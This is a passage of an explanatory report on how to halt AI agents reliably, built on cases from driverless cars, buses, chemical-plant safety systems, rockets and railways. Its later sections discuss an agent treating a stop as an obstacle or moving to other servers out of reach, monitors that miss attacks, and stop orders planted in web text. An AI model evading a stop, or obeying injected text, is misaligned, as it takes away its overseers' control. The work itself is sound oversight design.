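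Police notices are a slower tool. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, because there is no driver to ticket. The California State Assembly's briefing dates this power to 1 January 2026, but California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives 1 July. The later date fits the statute in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, under which the notices had to wait for the DMV's regulations. The notice carries no set penalty, and under the statute it creates no presumption that the car is unsafe. It doesn't stop a car that is driving badly, though it may help the DMV decide later whether to restrict a fleet.

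These rules are a fairly good model of an outside stop. They name the people who may give an order, set a deadline and require a competent person to answer calls. Manufacturers must also report immobilisations every month, noting whether the car was on railway tracks, was obstructing an emergency vehicle or had stopped within 50 metres of another of the company's stalled cars. By including the last item, the DMV treats a group stoppage as a separate hazard. The rules depend on a company that holds a permit, knows where all its cars are and wants to keep operating in California.

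### A bus maker's update channel

A manufacturer can have a means of disabling a vehicle that it has never advertised as such. In 2025 Ruter, which says it runs half of Norway's public transport (Fortune, 2025), tested two electric buses at an isolated site inside a mountain. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old model from the Dutch manufacturer VDL.

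Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Yutong bus, unlike the VDL bus, could receive software updates over the air. The manufacturer had direct digital access to each bus for updates and diagnostics, and could access the system controlling the battery and power supply through a mobile connection. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could therefore "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable.

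Yutong disputes this. It told Sustainable Bus, in *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, that it updates buses only with the operator's explicit approval, and that the updates affect comfort, diagnostics and the interface but not the vehicle's controls. A representative quoted in Jalopnik's *Norway Discovers Its Chinese-Made Buses Can Be Remotely Turned Off* said that updates require physical access to the bus. That is hard to reconcile with the mobile connection Ruter found, unless the buses he deals with are different. Ruter established that there is a route to the power system, but did not report that Yutong had ever used it to stop a bus or intended to.

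Whatever Yutong's intentions, anyone who can replace the software that runs a machine's power supply can probably stop the machine, and a faulty update could do it by accident. Updates also tend to go to many vehicles at once, so this method works well for stopping a fleet but poorly for stopping one bus in a convenient place.

The bus was easy to isolate because it had only one connection to the outside world. In response, Ruter is adding a mechanism that delays incoming signals so that its staff can inspect updates before they reach the bus. An operator with good reasons can thus take away the manufacturer's ability to disable a machine, but a delay that lets staff catch a malicious update would also hold up a legitimate emergency stop.

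AI agents can receive remote software updates too. A company that supplies an agent's program could send out a version that halts the agent, even where the operator runs a downloaded model that no provider can cut off. But an operator who runs a model independently can also refuse updates.

### Halting an agent halfway through a task

Software has no momentum, so an agent that loses its host machine stops almost immediately. The harm comes from what it leaves unfinished. Suppose an agent pays a supplier and then marks the invoice as paid. If someone halts it between the two steps, the money has gone but the accounts don't show it, and the clerk who takes over may pay again. If the agent marks the invoice first, a halt between the steps leaves the accounts showing a payment the supplier never received. A bank can prevent the double payment by refusing a second transfer with the same reference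 number, but only if the clerk reuses that number.

Databases have long handled interruptions well by using *transactions*, groups of changes that the database applies either completely or not at all. If an agent stops partway through a transaction, the database discards the partial work, so halting the agent at that point carries little risk. But a transaction usually covers a single database, and agents tend to work across several systems. If an agent changes a customer's address, adjusts the bill and e-mails a confirmation, no single operation can undo all three steps, and the agent can't take back the e-mail at all.

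In a hospital, the safe order of steps may depend on the patient. If an agent is halted while replacing one drug prescription with another, the patient is left with neither drug if the agent cancelled the old prescription first, and may get both if it added the new one first. Nobody at a cloud company could say which is worse, because that is a medical question. Other hospital tasks have no good stopping point. If an agent forwards urgent laboratory results to doctors, the safe state is for a nurse to take over, and a halt that alerts no one is dangerous because nothing appears to be wrong.

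OnStar's method suggests a gentler approach of removing the agent's most dangerous abilities first and leaving those it needs to finish its work in an orderly way. An outside party with the right credentials could block new payments while letting the agent record the ones it has already made. The outside party could also imitate the ignition block by letting the agent finish current tasks but not start new ones. Both are easier if the designers have favoured reversible actions.

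A gentle stop gives a misbehaving agent extra time, which it may use to do more damage. If an agent is sending $10,000 a minute to the wrong accounts, and an abrupt stop would cost $5,000 to clean up, waiting more than 30 seconds for a clean stopping point loses more money than it saves. An operator might be able to estimate both the rate of loss and the cleanup cost. A victim would generally know only the rate of loss, and a provider may know neither, because it sees requests to a model but not their effects.

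For this reason, the clean-up is probably best left to the program around the model, which keeps running without it. Designers could have the program finish or reverse the current step, save a record and alert a person when the model is cut off. This would resemble the fallback that California requires of driverless cars, with the advantage of not relying on the judgement of the model that has just misbehaved. It fails if the outside party shuts down the host machine, because the program stops too.

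### Thousands of agents at once

If a provider withdraws a model after one customer's agents misbehave, every other customer's agents on that model stop too, some of them halfway through a payment or a prescription. The people who take over their work will face the same problem as Waymo's remote staff, since a team able to rescue a few stalled tasks a day will be overwhelmed by a thousand in a morning. When the model comes back, all the agents may retry at once and overload the systems they use.

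Waymo could tell its fleet to park and then bring the cars back in waves because it operated all of them and knew where each one was. A model provider, by contrast, serves many separate businesses and generally can't tell which agents are in the middle of a delicate task. It could still give warning of a shutdown when the danger allows, or restore service in stages. It could also switch customers to an older model instead of cutting off their service, although an unfamiliar model in the middle of a task might make mistakes of its own.

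The prospect of this damage also makes providers less likely to order a stop. A provider that must halt thousands of useful agents to stop one dangerous one will hesitate, perhaps for hours, and would have good reason to if its customers included a hospital. Being able to halt a single account or task removes most of this dilemma, but some of the business platforms that Staufer and colleagues reviewed lacked that ability.

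## How reliable a stop must be: lessons from industrial controllers

Chemical plants and rocket launch sites have numerical standards for how often a stop may fail. Nobody seems to have published such a figure for taking over a drone, so these two industries are a better guide to what "reliably" could mean for stopping an AI agent.

### How a plant stops

An ordinary industrial controller keeps a process running. To keep a tank half full, for example, the controller reads a level sensor, compares the reading with the target, and opens or closes a valve. The controller could also shut the process down, but engineers don't like to depend on it for that in an emergency, because a fault in the controller may have caused the emergency.

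Hazardous plants therefore have a separate safety instrumented system, which monitors the process and intervenes only when a measurement crosses a limit. It typically consists of sensors, "logic solvers" and final control elements, according to Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware ‘will likely continue’ threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector*. In the tank, a second sensor would detect that the level was too high, and the logic solver, a dedicated computer, would automatically signal the final element to close the inlet valve.

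There is usually an emergency-stop button as well. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a supplier's guide, calls the button a "complementary protective measure", meaning a backup to the main way of reducing risk. One reason is presumably that someone nearby has to notice the danger and press the button, which nobody did in time at the escalator near Boston. A kill switch for an AI agent also depends on someone noticing the danger and using it, so it should back up something that halts the agent automatically.

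IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. *Stop Categories*, in a Universal Robots manual for robot arms, explains that they differ in what happens to the machine's power.

| Category | What happens | Example | Rough equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | A conveyor belt that friction halts almost immediately | Shutting down the host machine in the middle of a step |
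| 1 | The machine stops under control, then power goes off | A heavy saw blade that needs a powered brake | Finishing or reversing the current step, then shutting down |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power | A robot arm that waits in position for the next part | Pausing the agent while its program and credentials stay live |

*Stop Category*, a glossary from the sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 stops in an emergency and reserves them for changes of operating mode. This is probably because a category 2 stop leaves the power on, so a fault could set the machine moving again. wenglor allows either category 0 or category 1 in an emergency, while the trade magazine Control Design favours category 1. The better choice depends on the machine, since cutting all power to the saw would also disable its brake.

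A paused AI agent still has everything it needs to resume. Staufer and colleagues counted 20 of 30 agents as having a way to pause or stop them. Some of those 20 may only have a way to pause, which a plant engineer would not consider an emergency stop.

### How often a safety system may fail

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, grades them by *safety integrity level*, or SIL. For a system that acts only when something goes wrong, the level depends on the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails when needed. Engineers Ireland, a professional body, gives the permitted ranges.

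| Level | Permitted probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the system reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

How often a stop fails depends on how often it is needed as well as on how reliable it is. Suppose a tank would overflow once every ten years without protection. A SIL 2 system that fails once in 500 demands would reduce this to once in 5,000 years. But if a model provider had to halt misbehaving agents 1,000 times a year, a stop with the same failure rate would leave about two of them running every year.

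The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, explains that engineers choose a safety integrity level (SIL) after analysing the hazard. No single level is therefore correct for all AI agents. An agent that controls a hospital's prescriptions might need a much higher level than one that sorts holiday photographs, which hardly needs even SIL 1, the lowest level.

### What it takes to prove 0.999

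A flight termination system destroys or shuts down a rocket that strays towards people. US federal rules require "a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence" where a failure could do the most harm, according to eCFR's *Safety criteria* as of August 2026. The requirement applies separately to the equipment on the rocket and any equipment on the ground. If stopping the rocket requires both, and each just meets the standard, both will work about 99.8 percent of the time.

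The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) already contained this figure. The FAA (2026) announced that all launch licensing moved to the current rules in March 2026.

One way to prove a reliability figure is to test the system many times and count the failures. Suppose a system works with probability 0.999. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. To claim 95 percent confidence, a tester needs enough tests that a system no better than 0.999 would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all by luck:

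0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

The system therefore has to pass 2,995 tests without a failure. If it fails once, the tester needs about 4,700 tests in total. Ten successful shutdowns in a row support a claim of only about 74 percent reliability at the same confidence.

The Safety and Reliability Society calls this kind of exercise reliability demonstration testing. The launch rules require "commensurate design, analysis, and testing" rather than the destruction of 2,995 rockets. Engineers test components under harsher conditions than they expect in flight, work out how component failures could combine, and calculate a reliability for the whole system. The resulting 0.999 depends on how completely the engineers have listed the things that can go wrong.

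The standard also depends on the possible harm. The strict standard applies if any foreseeable failure would cause an average of more than 0.01 casualties (one per hundred such failures) in areas the operator doesn't control. A weaker standard applies between 0.001 and 0.01. For this range, the FAA's draft *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025) proposed a reliability of 0.900 at 95 percent confidence. Proving that by testing alone would take only 29 tests without a failure. Below 0.001, no termination system is required.

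Two other parts of the draft would apply well to AI agents. The draft counts destroying a healthy rocket as a failure of the termination system, so a system can't score well just by being quick to fire. It also assigns zero reliability to a system that can't survive the conditions in which it would have to act. A stop for an AI agent that needs the operator's network to be working would therefore score zero for any emergency in which the agent has brought the network down.

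### Why rockets now carry their own stop

Flight termination is one of the clearest examples of an outside stop. The Range Commanders Council sets common rules for US test ranges. Under its 2025 standard, a range's safety staff control the termination system, and the launch company may not activate it without their approval. The company accepts this as a condition of flying there, much as a robotaxi company accepts California's rules to keep its permit.

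Traditionally, a range officer watched a rocket's tracking data and sent a destruct command by radio. Because sending the command takes time, the officer could have as little as 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide, according to Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*, Stephen Purdy, the general in charge of launches at Cape Canaveral, estimated that a launch used about 16 range systems when a person operated the destruct system and about five when it was automatic.

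SpaceX made the first operational flight with an automatic flight termination system on 19 February 2017, according to Patrick Space Force Base's *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space*. A presentation published by the UN's space office, UNOOSA (2019), describes such a system as a self-contained unit on the rocket, with redundant processors and navigation sensors, that applies rules written in software. People still decide when a rocket should be destroyed, but they do so before launch, when they have more than 2.5 seconds to decide. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) reported that these systems were gradually replacing ground staff and equipment.

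The rules in eCFR require termination when reliable data show that the rocket has crossed a safety limit. If flying on could take the rocket past a limit, they also require termination when the tracking data have become invalid, or when the rocket is approaching a condition likely to damage the termination system, so that it is stopped while that is still possible.

Under similar rules, an AI agent's program could halt it if the monitoring failed, or before it took a step that would put it where the stop could not reach it, such as moving to another company's servers. This would cause some unnecessary halts, but it would avoid having to catch an agent after it had escaped.

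Automatic termination can also take effect late. On 20 April 2023, SpaceX's Starship left its planned path during its first full test flight. The automatic system issued a destruct command, but the rocket broke up only after what the FAA (2023) called an "unexpected delay". The trade publication Payload puts the delay at 40 seconds, while Fortune (2023), citing Elon Musk, reported nearly a minute. SpaceX then upgraded the system, and the 63 corrective actions in the accident report included additional testing of it.

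The system detected the problem and made the right decision but failed at the last step, where the command has to have a physical effect. It would have passed a test that checked only whether it issued the command.

The same could happen with an AI agent if a provider revokes a key but some of its servers keep accepting it. If they accepted it for another 40 seconds, an agent that takes a step every two seconds would take 20 more steps. The useful measurement is the time from the stop order to the agent's last action, including any tool calls already under way.

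### Multiplying the conditions

Once someone has noticed that an agent is misbehaving, five of the six conditions for an outside stop remain, from finding the agent to keeping it halted. If each holds nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the stop works about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). For the stop to work 99.9% of the time, each condition can fail only about once in 5,000 attempts.

Proving 0.9998 for just one condition would take nearly 15,000 tests without a failure. Testing the whole sequence from the order to the halt would still take only 2,995.

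Noticing the misbehaviour may be the weakest part of stopping an agent. Anthropic's monitoring missed half of the simulated attacks that Axios described. If real misbehaviour were as hard to spot, even a perfect stop would halt no more than half of the agents that needed it.

The figure of 0.59 depends on the five conditions being independent, and they probably aren't. An operator who hides where an agent runs is also likely to be slow to answer the phone. Even with dependence, the chance that the stop works can only range from 0.5, if no two failures ever happened together, to 0.9, if all five always did. Real failures probably cluster to some extent, so 0.59 may be slightly too low.

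Assuming that failures are independent is much more dangerous when there are backups. Suppose two stops each fail once in 1,000 attempts, and either one is enough to halt the agent. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million attempts. If a tenth of each stop's failures come from a shared cause, both fail together about once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred times as often.

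In a *common-cause failure*, a single cause disables several parts of a system. The FAA's draft recommends having redundant components and keeping them physically apart, so that a fire or a shock doesn't destroy both copies at once. But distance doesn't help if both copies run the same faulty software. San Francisco's power cut was also a common cause, since it affected both Waymo's cars and the mobile networks they relied on for help.

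If a provider uses the same control panel to close an agent's account and to revoke its key, an outage of the panel disables both stops, so they are not independent.

### Triton and the plant that lost its safety system

In 2017 intruders gained control of the safety system at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. They used malware called Triton, which the US government attributes to a Russian state research institute, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). The plant shut down in June and again in August. Its owners blamed the first shutdown on a mechanical glitch and called in investigators only after the second, according to a press report that InfoSec News circulated.

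Luckily, bugs in the malware made several safety controllers detect an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state. A US defence review, *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), also found that the system under attack triggered the shutdown itself.

If the malware had worked as intended, the plant might have kept running normally without protection, and the operators might not have found out until they needed that protection. The FBI concluded that the intruders could have caused serious physical damage and deaths if the plant had then entered an unsafe state.

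The safety system had its own controllers and a separate function, which is a reasonable defence against a worn valve or a faulty sensor. But the intruders could reach it from the plant's other networks, so weaknesses in those networks also exposed the safety system. A stop must not share weaknesses with the system it stops. The FBI recommends keeping safety systems on isolated networks and their controllers in locked cabinets.

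Isolating an AI agent's stop system, as this advice suggests, would make it harder to attack but would also prevent an outside party from triggering it remotely. Any channel that lets an outside party halt the agent also gives intruders another way to reach the stop system. Designers could reduce this risk with a channel that can only order a halt and can't change settings, although someone could still misuse it to cause needless halts.

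A more ordinary mistake would be to run the stop on the same machine as the agent and under the same administrator account. An agent with administrator rights could accidentally disable its own stop while removing programs it thought were unnecessary. A provider's ability to cut off the model is less exposed to this risk, because the agent normally has no access to the provider's internal controls unless its job is to maintain them.

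### Why figures for faults don't cover opponents

After the August attack, the Triton intruders got back into one of the plant's file servers to find out how the plant had responded, according to the FBI. Reliability figures are based on the assumption that future emergencies will resemble the tests. That assumption is more reasonable for worn valves than for intruders, who can study the plant's response and change their methods.

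Suppose a stop works in 9,999 out of 10,000 equally common situations and always fails in the remaining one. It has about a 74 percent chance of passing 2,995 random tests without a failure, and passing would be the right result for ordinary use, where its reliability is 0.9999. But the tests only measure how often the bad situation occurs by chance. An opponent who discovers that situation and can bring it about will defeat the stop every time.

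Software makes this harder even without an opponent. A programming error is in every copy from the start, rather than developing through wear, and it causes a failure whenever the right circumstances arise. For this reason, as the equipment maker ABB explains, a failure rate isn't enough to show that a safety system meets its SIL. Engineers also have to assess the system's architecture and how well its design guards against such *systematic* faults.

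An AI agent that is stuck in a loop or has misread an invoice is like an ordinary fault. It isn't trying to avoid being stopped, so the usual reliability figures for industrial stops should apply to it fairly well. An agent that treats the stop as an obstacle to finishing its task is more like an intruder attacking the controller, whether or not it "wants" anything in the human sense. A model update could turn the first kind of agent into the second, so test results for last month's version may not apply to this month's.

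Against an opponent, it makes more sense to have skilled people try to defeat the stop, then report how much access they had, how long they tried and whether they succeeded. The results are useful evidence, but they can't justify a reliability figure such as "0.999 at 95 percent confidence".

It isn't clear whether any company has published even the simpler kind of evidence for stopping an AI agent. The documentation that Staufer and colleagues reviewed shows that many agents have a stop, but not how often it works. Experiments on whether models obey a shutdown instruction measure only one part of the sequence, and an external stop shouldn't depend on the model's obedience.

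The missing figures would be inexpensive to collect. If each trial takes a minute, a company could halt a test agent 2,995 times in about 50 hours on one machine, or in an hour on 50 machines. To be comparable with the evidence for other safety systems, the results would need to include the number of failures, the time each halt took, the agent's tasks and the software version. US launch rules also require a team independent of the developers to test safety-critical software. The same rule would be sensible for AI companies that want others to trust their kill switches.

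## Telling a genuine stop command from a forged or mistaken one

A stop command that always works can still do harm if an unauthorized person sends it or an operator sends it by mistake. Forged signals, a borrowed password and a typing error have each shut down machines that were working properly.

### False stop signals on Polish railways

Railway staff in Poland can send an emergency radio signal, called radio-stop, that brakes any train receiving it. On 25 August 2023, someone sent it without authorization near Szczecin, in the north-west. CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland* reports that more than 20 trains stopped at about 23:30 and that traffic resumed at around 02:00. More false signals followed on other lines. On 29 August they halted 25 trains in four regions by early afternoon, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates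 further cases of railway disruptions* (2023).

By then, police had arrested two men in the eastern city of Białystok, one of them a serving police officer, and seized radio equipment from their homes. The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack* reported that a government security official alleged the sabotage supported Russia. Białystok is on the other side of the country from Szczecin, so the two men may not have been involved in the first stoppage.

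The trains stopped because their receivers couldn't check who had sent the signal. Ireneusz Merchel, who headed the company that managed the network, still defended keeping the system. In Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK*, he said that it had prevented many dangerous events and that unauthorised use was fairly common. He said such use delayed passenger trains by between a few dozen seconds and less than twenty minutes. Traffic near Szczecin, however, had stopped for much longer. In Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*, he later said that a dispatcher and the driver now contact each other at once to check whether the signal was real. If it wasn't, the trains move on within minutes.

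Stopping first and checking afterwards makes sense when a false stop causes a delay of minutes and missing a real one could kill people. *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*, Zubrzycka-Wasil's account of a state audit, reports that a failure of traffic control equipment in March 2022 delayed 1,328 Polish trains and took another 457 out of service. That is far more disruption than false stop signals caused on any reported day.

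Merchel also said that false signals never affect safety, but Poland's security agency, ABW, disagrees. In April 2025 its officers and the police caught a 57-year-old man who had been halting trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year. ABW's *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* says he risked causing a large-scale transport disaster. Catching him took several months and help from several other services, because an unsigned radio signal doesn't identify its sender.

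Replacing the signal has been slow. Merchel estimated in 2023 that new radios would cost about 200 million zlotys (roughly $50 million), mostly for the train companies. In January 2025 the infrastructure ministry told parliament that the network company would study a version of the signal that is harder to imitate (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). It said the old system could be switched off completely only once digital radio was running, and it couldn't give a date for that. The digital project covers about 13,800 km of line. In February 2026 the network company announced that digital radio would soon operate on about 1,500 km (Polskie Linie Kolejowe, *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce*, 2026).

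### The brake link on American freight trains

An American freight train carries a device on its last car that sends brake pressure readings to the locomotive by radio. The driver can also use this link to apply the brakes from the rear. In July 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned in *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* that every version of the link has weak authentication (CVE-2025-1727). The link can detect a garbled message but can't establish who sent it. CISA said a forged command could stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. The agency knew of no attacks that had used the weakness.

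The industry had long known about the problem. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* reports that Neil Smith, one of the two researchers CISA credits, found it in 2012 and later learned that someone had told the Association of American Railroads in 2005. Smith says the association wanted real-world proof, which he could hardly provide safely. According to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, the association's vice-president for security argued in 2016 that the industry had never seen "a cyber-driven derailment" outside of testing.

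The absence of past attacks is poor evidence about opponents, who may not have tried yet. CISA's Chris Butera gave a better reason for calm when he told SecurityWeek that a widespread attack would be difficult because an attacker would need access to the tracks, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol. Smith thinks an attacker could shut down the whole national network. The Polish incidents suggest that even a few people can cause repeated local stoppages, which is far less than Smith fears but more than an isolated nuisance.

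In response to the 2025 advisory, the association's spokeswoman told Stephens that railroads would continue to "put concerted effort into advancing next-generation End-of-Train devices", but she gave him no date for retiring the old ones (Stephens, 2025, *Cybersecurity agency issues warning about end-of-train device vulnerability*).

The other estimates of the timetable come from people with a stake in it:

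| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Ondas (2025), which developed the new radio standard | Upgrades begin in 2026, covering about 25,000 locomotives and 45,000 end-of-train devices |
| Smith, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive | New systems ready in 2027 at the earliest |
| Smith, quoted by FDD | Full replacement takes more than five years and costs more than $7 billion |

Smith's figure is about $100,000 for each of the 70,000 devices, so it either includes much more than the devices or is too high. No cheaper repair is in sight, because the weakness is in the protocol itself. Siemens, which makes some of the equipment, says no software fix is planned.

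The same kind of link has also failed to deliver a genuine stop command. On 4 October 2018 a Union Pacific train with 105 cars was running downhill in Wyoming when its brakes failed to slow it. The driver ordered emergency braking at 28 mph. A blockage in the train's air line kept the command from spreading through the cars, and the backup radio command to the last car never arrived. The train hit a stationary one at about 55 mph, killing both crew members. NTSB's *Collision of Union Pacific Railroad Train MGRCY04 with a Stationary Train* (2020), the federal accident report, found that the equipment stopped sending the radio command after two minutes. It could also lose contact with the last car for more than 16 minutes before warning the crew.

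The link was open to strangers and unreliable for the driver. Adding checks to keep out forged commands can make a link less reliable, because each check can also reject a genuine command. If an emergency order has to pass five independent checks, and each wrongly rejects one genuine order in a hundred, about 5 percent of genuine orders fail (1 − 0.99⁵). That is roughly fifty times the failure rate that US launch rules allow for the rocket termination systems with the strictest reliability requirement.

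How many checks a stop command should have to pass therefore depends on how much harm a false stop would do compared with a missed one. Poland's railways can tolerate a stop signal with very few checks because a halted train is usually safe. A stop command for an AI agent that sorts photographs could have equally few. An agent that manages a hospital's prescriptions needs more checks, and people on call who can complete them quickly.

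### A borrowed password and a typing error

In February 2010 more than 100 customers of Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, found that their cars wouldn't start or their horns wouldn't stop. Some missed work and had to call tow trucks. The cars carried starter-interrupt devices, which the dealership controlled over the internet. *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010) reports that police arrested a fired employee, aged 20, and charged him with breach of computer security.

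Infosecurity Magazine's *Disgruntled employee accused of remotely disabling over 100 cars* reported that a former dealership employee allegedly did this with another employee's password, after the dealership had closed his account when he left. At first people blamed a system failure, much as the owners of the plant that Triton attacked blamed a mechanical glitch. The trouble ended only when the dealership reset its passwords, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010).

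Better protection for the signal to the cars in Texas wouldn't have helped, because the commands came from a valid account on the real system. *Authentication* checks that a command comes from its claimed sender, while *authorization* determines who may give which commands. Poland had a clear rule about who could use radio-stop, but the receivers couldn't enforce it without authentication. The Texas system did authenticate its users, but a password identifies an account and can't show who is typing. Its authorization rule also seems to have been loose, since one account could disable more than a hundred cars.

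A command from an authorised person can still be wrong. On 28 February 2017, an engineer at the cloud company Amazon Web Services meant to switch off a few servers in its storage service but entered part of the command incorrectly. The command removed more servers than intended and disrupted the service, which many websites relied on, for about four hours. According to Amazon's public account, the engineer was authorised and was following an established procedure. The company then changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a system below the capacity it needs.

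Sometimes the only dispute is over whether whoever stopped a machine had the right to do so. Zubrzycka-Wasil describes 30 Polish trains that stopped working after a rival of their manufacturer won the contract to maintain them. Hackers hired by the maintenance company found code that immobilised a train if, for example, it stood too long at a competitor's workshop. They suspected that the manufacturer had added the code deliberately. If so, checking the software's origin would have found nothing wrong, because it came from the company that built the trains. The objection is that the manufacturer had no right to use its access in that way.

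### What each safeguard adds and costs

A *digital signature* shows that someone with a particular secret key approved a message. The sender's computer uses the key to calculate a long number from the exact text of the command. The receiver checks the number with a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't create one. The check fails if anyone changes the command after it is signed.

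The main drawback of signed commands is that the keys have to be managed. Each machine needs the right public key in advance, and a genuine order will fail if the secret key has expired or its holder has lost it. Signed commands also depend on sound cryptography, since anyone who could work out the secret key from the public one could forge orders.

A signature doesn't show when someone sent a command, so an old order could still look valid if it arrived again a month later. A *freshness check* deals with this by adding to each command a time or a number that the receiver accepts only once. The check can reject a genuine order if the sender's and receiver's clocks disagree or a poor connection delays the message.

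*Narrow scope* limits what a valid command can do. A credential might let its holder halt an agent but not give it new instructions, or halt no more than ten agents an hour. If the Texas system had let users disable only ten cars a day, disabling a hundred would have taken ten days, and complaints would probably have started on the first. But the same kind of limit also slows a legitimate response to a widespread problem. Someone who can halt only ten agents an hour would need 20 hours to stop 200 misbehaving copies.

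With two-person approval, one stolen password isn't enough to send a stop command, and a second person has the chance to notice a mistake. It also takes time. If each of two people answers within five minutes nine times out of ten, both do so only 81 percent of the time. Allowing any two out of five people to approve raises this to more than 99.9 percent, provided their absences are independent, but it also gives a thief more passwords to steal. A second person who approves everything out of habit adds delay but little protection.

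*Logs* make a false stop much easier to undo, though they don't prevent one. After the Texas incident, the system's supplier changed the passwords and gave the dealership a list of actions that would reverse everything the former employee had done, according to F&I Magazine's *PayTeck's System Blocks Damage From Inside Invasion*. The supplier presumably worked these out from a record of his commands. A log has to be stored where the intruder can't edit it, and it may hold customers' private information.

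None of these measures would have dealt with all three incidents:

| Measure | Forged signals in Poland | Borrowed password in Texas | Typing error at Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Would have blocked them | No help, since the account was valid | No help |
| Freshness check | Useful only alongside signatures | No help | No help |
| Narrow scope | Little help without signatures | Fewer cars disabled | Fewer servers lost; Amazon added a limit afterwards |
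| Two-person approval | No help without signatures | Would probably have blocked it | Might have caught it |
| Log | Little help, since the signal names no sender | Probably helped to reverse the commands | Helps to show what went wrong |

A designer can ease the dilemma by requiring less proof for less harmful commands. For instance, one authorised person could halt an AI agent immediately, but a second would have to agree before anyone deleted its files or shut down every other agent on the same model. This resembles the Polish practice of stopping first and checking afterwards.

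The designer also has to decide what happens if the second person never replies. An agent that resumes by default may go back to causing damage, but if it stays halted, anyone with one stolen credential can keep it offline. For an agent that handles money, staying halted is probably better, because its owner will notice and complain.

### A thousand wrong stops for every ten right ones

An authorised person can also stop the wrong agent because a monitoring system raised a false alarm. Such mistakes are likely to be common, even with a very good monitor, because most agents are behaving properly at any given moment.

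Suppose a monitor watches a million agents for one day, a total of a million agent-days, and ten of the agents are truly errant. It detects 99 percent of the errant ones and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the others. If every alarm leads to a stop:

- correct stops: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, or about 10
- wrong stops: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only about one stop in a hundred is correct. Better detection would hardly change this, because even a perfect detector would find only ten misbehaving agents. For half the stops to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from about 0.1 percent to about 0.001 percent.

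A second check can have much the same effect. Suppose a human reviewer checks all of the roughly 1,010 alarms, confirming 90 percent of the true ones and rejecting 99 percent of the false ones. About nine correct stops and ten wrong ones remain, and one errant agent keeps running. At five minutes per alarm, the reviews take about 84 hours, which would occupy more than ten people full-time that day.

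These numbers are invented, and real monitors may do worse. If the monitor missed half of the misbehaving agents, as Anthropic's did with simulated attacks, it would find only five of the ten and still produce 1,000 wrong stops.

A monitor may be worth using even if it makes 1,000 wrong stops a day. If it also stops an average of 9.9 errant agents a day, each of which would have done $100,000 of damage, it prevents $990,000 of damage a day. At $50 each, the wrong stops cost $50,000 a day, but at $5,000 each they cost $5 million, about five times the damage prevented. Making stops cheaper and easier to reverse can therefore be as useful as making the monitor more accurate.

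False alarms would affect some operators more than others. An agent whose job is to delete old backups might look destructive every night, and its operator would soon ask for an exemption. The exemption would reduce the number of wrong stops, but the monitor would miss an agent that deletes the wrong backups. Staff who see a hundred alarms for each real problem may also stop looking closely at any of them.

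### Why an agent can't trust a stop order it reads

A language model receives the operator's instructions, web pages, e-mails and tool results as a single stretch of text. The program around the model usually labels the parts, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight than a web page. But this training only makes the model tend to favor the operator's instructions, which is much weaker than checking who sent a message. The words of an e-mail don't prove who wrote them, so a message that claims to come from the police looks the same to the model whether or not it does.

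If shopping agents halted whenever they read an order to do so, a dishonest shop could post such an order in the reviews of a competitor's products, and every agent that read the reviews would give up before buying anything. But if agents ignored such orders, a hospital couldn't use a written message to stop an agent that was damaging its records. The model has no good way to distinguish the hospital's message from the shop's. Whether models actually obey such text is a separate question, and so is whether false information can steer them off course, as false satellite signals did to the helicopter in Texas.

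Some agents can safely obey any request to stop, but an agent halfway through a payment or a change of prescription can do harm by stopping. An agent that obeys stop requests from unverified people may also obey their other requests, as the agent in Perez's display-name case did.

A better arrangement sends the stop command to the program that runs the model, so the model never has to judge whether the command is genuine. The program checks the signature, freshness and scope, as ordinary software would, and ends the loop if they pass. If someone sends a stop order as text, the program could treat it as a tip and alert the operator, which would give the hospital some chance of being heard without giving the shop control.

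### Agent identifiers and authenticated channels

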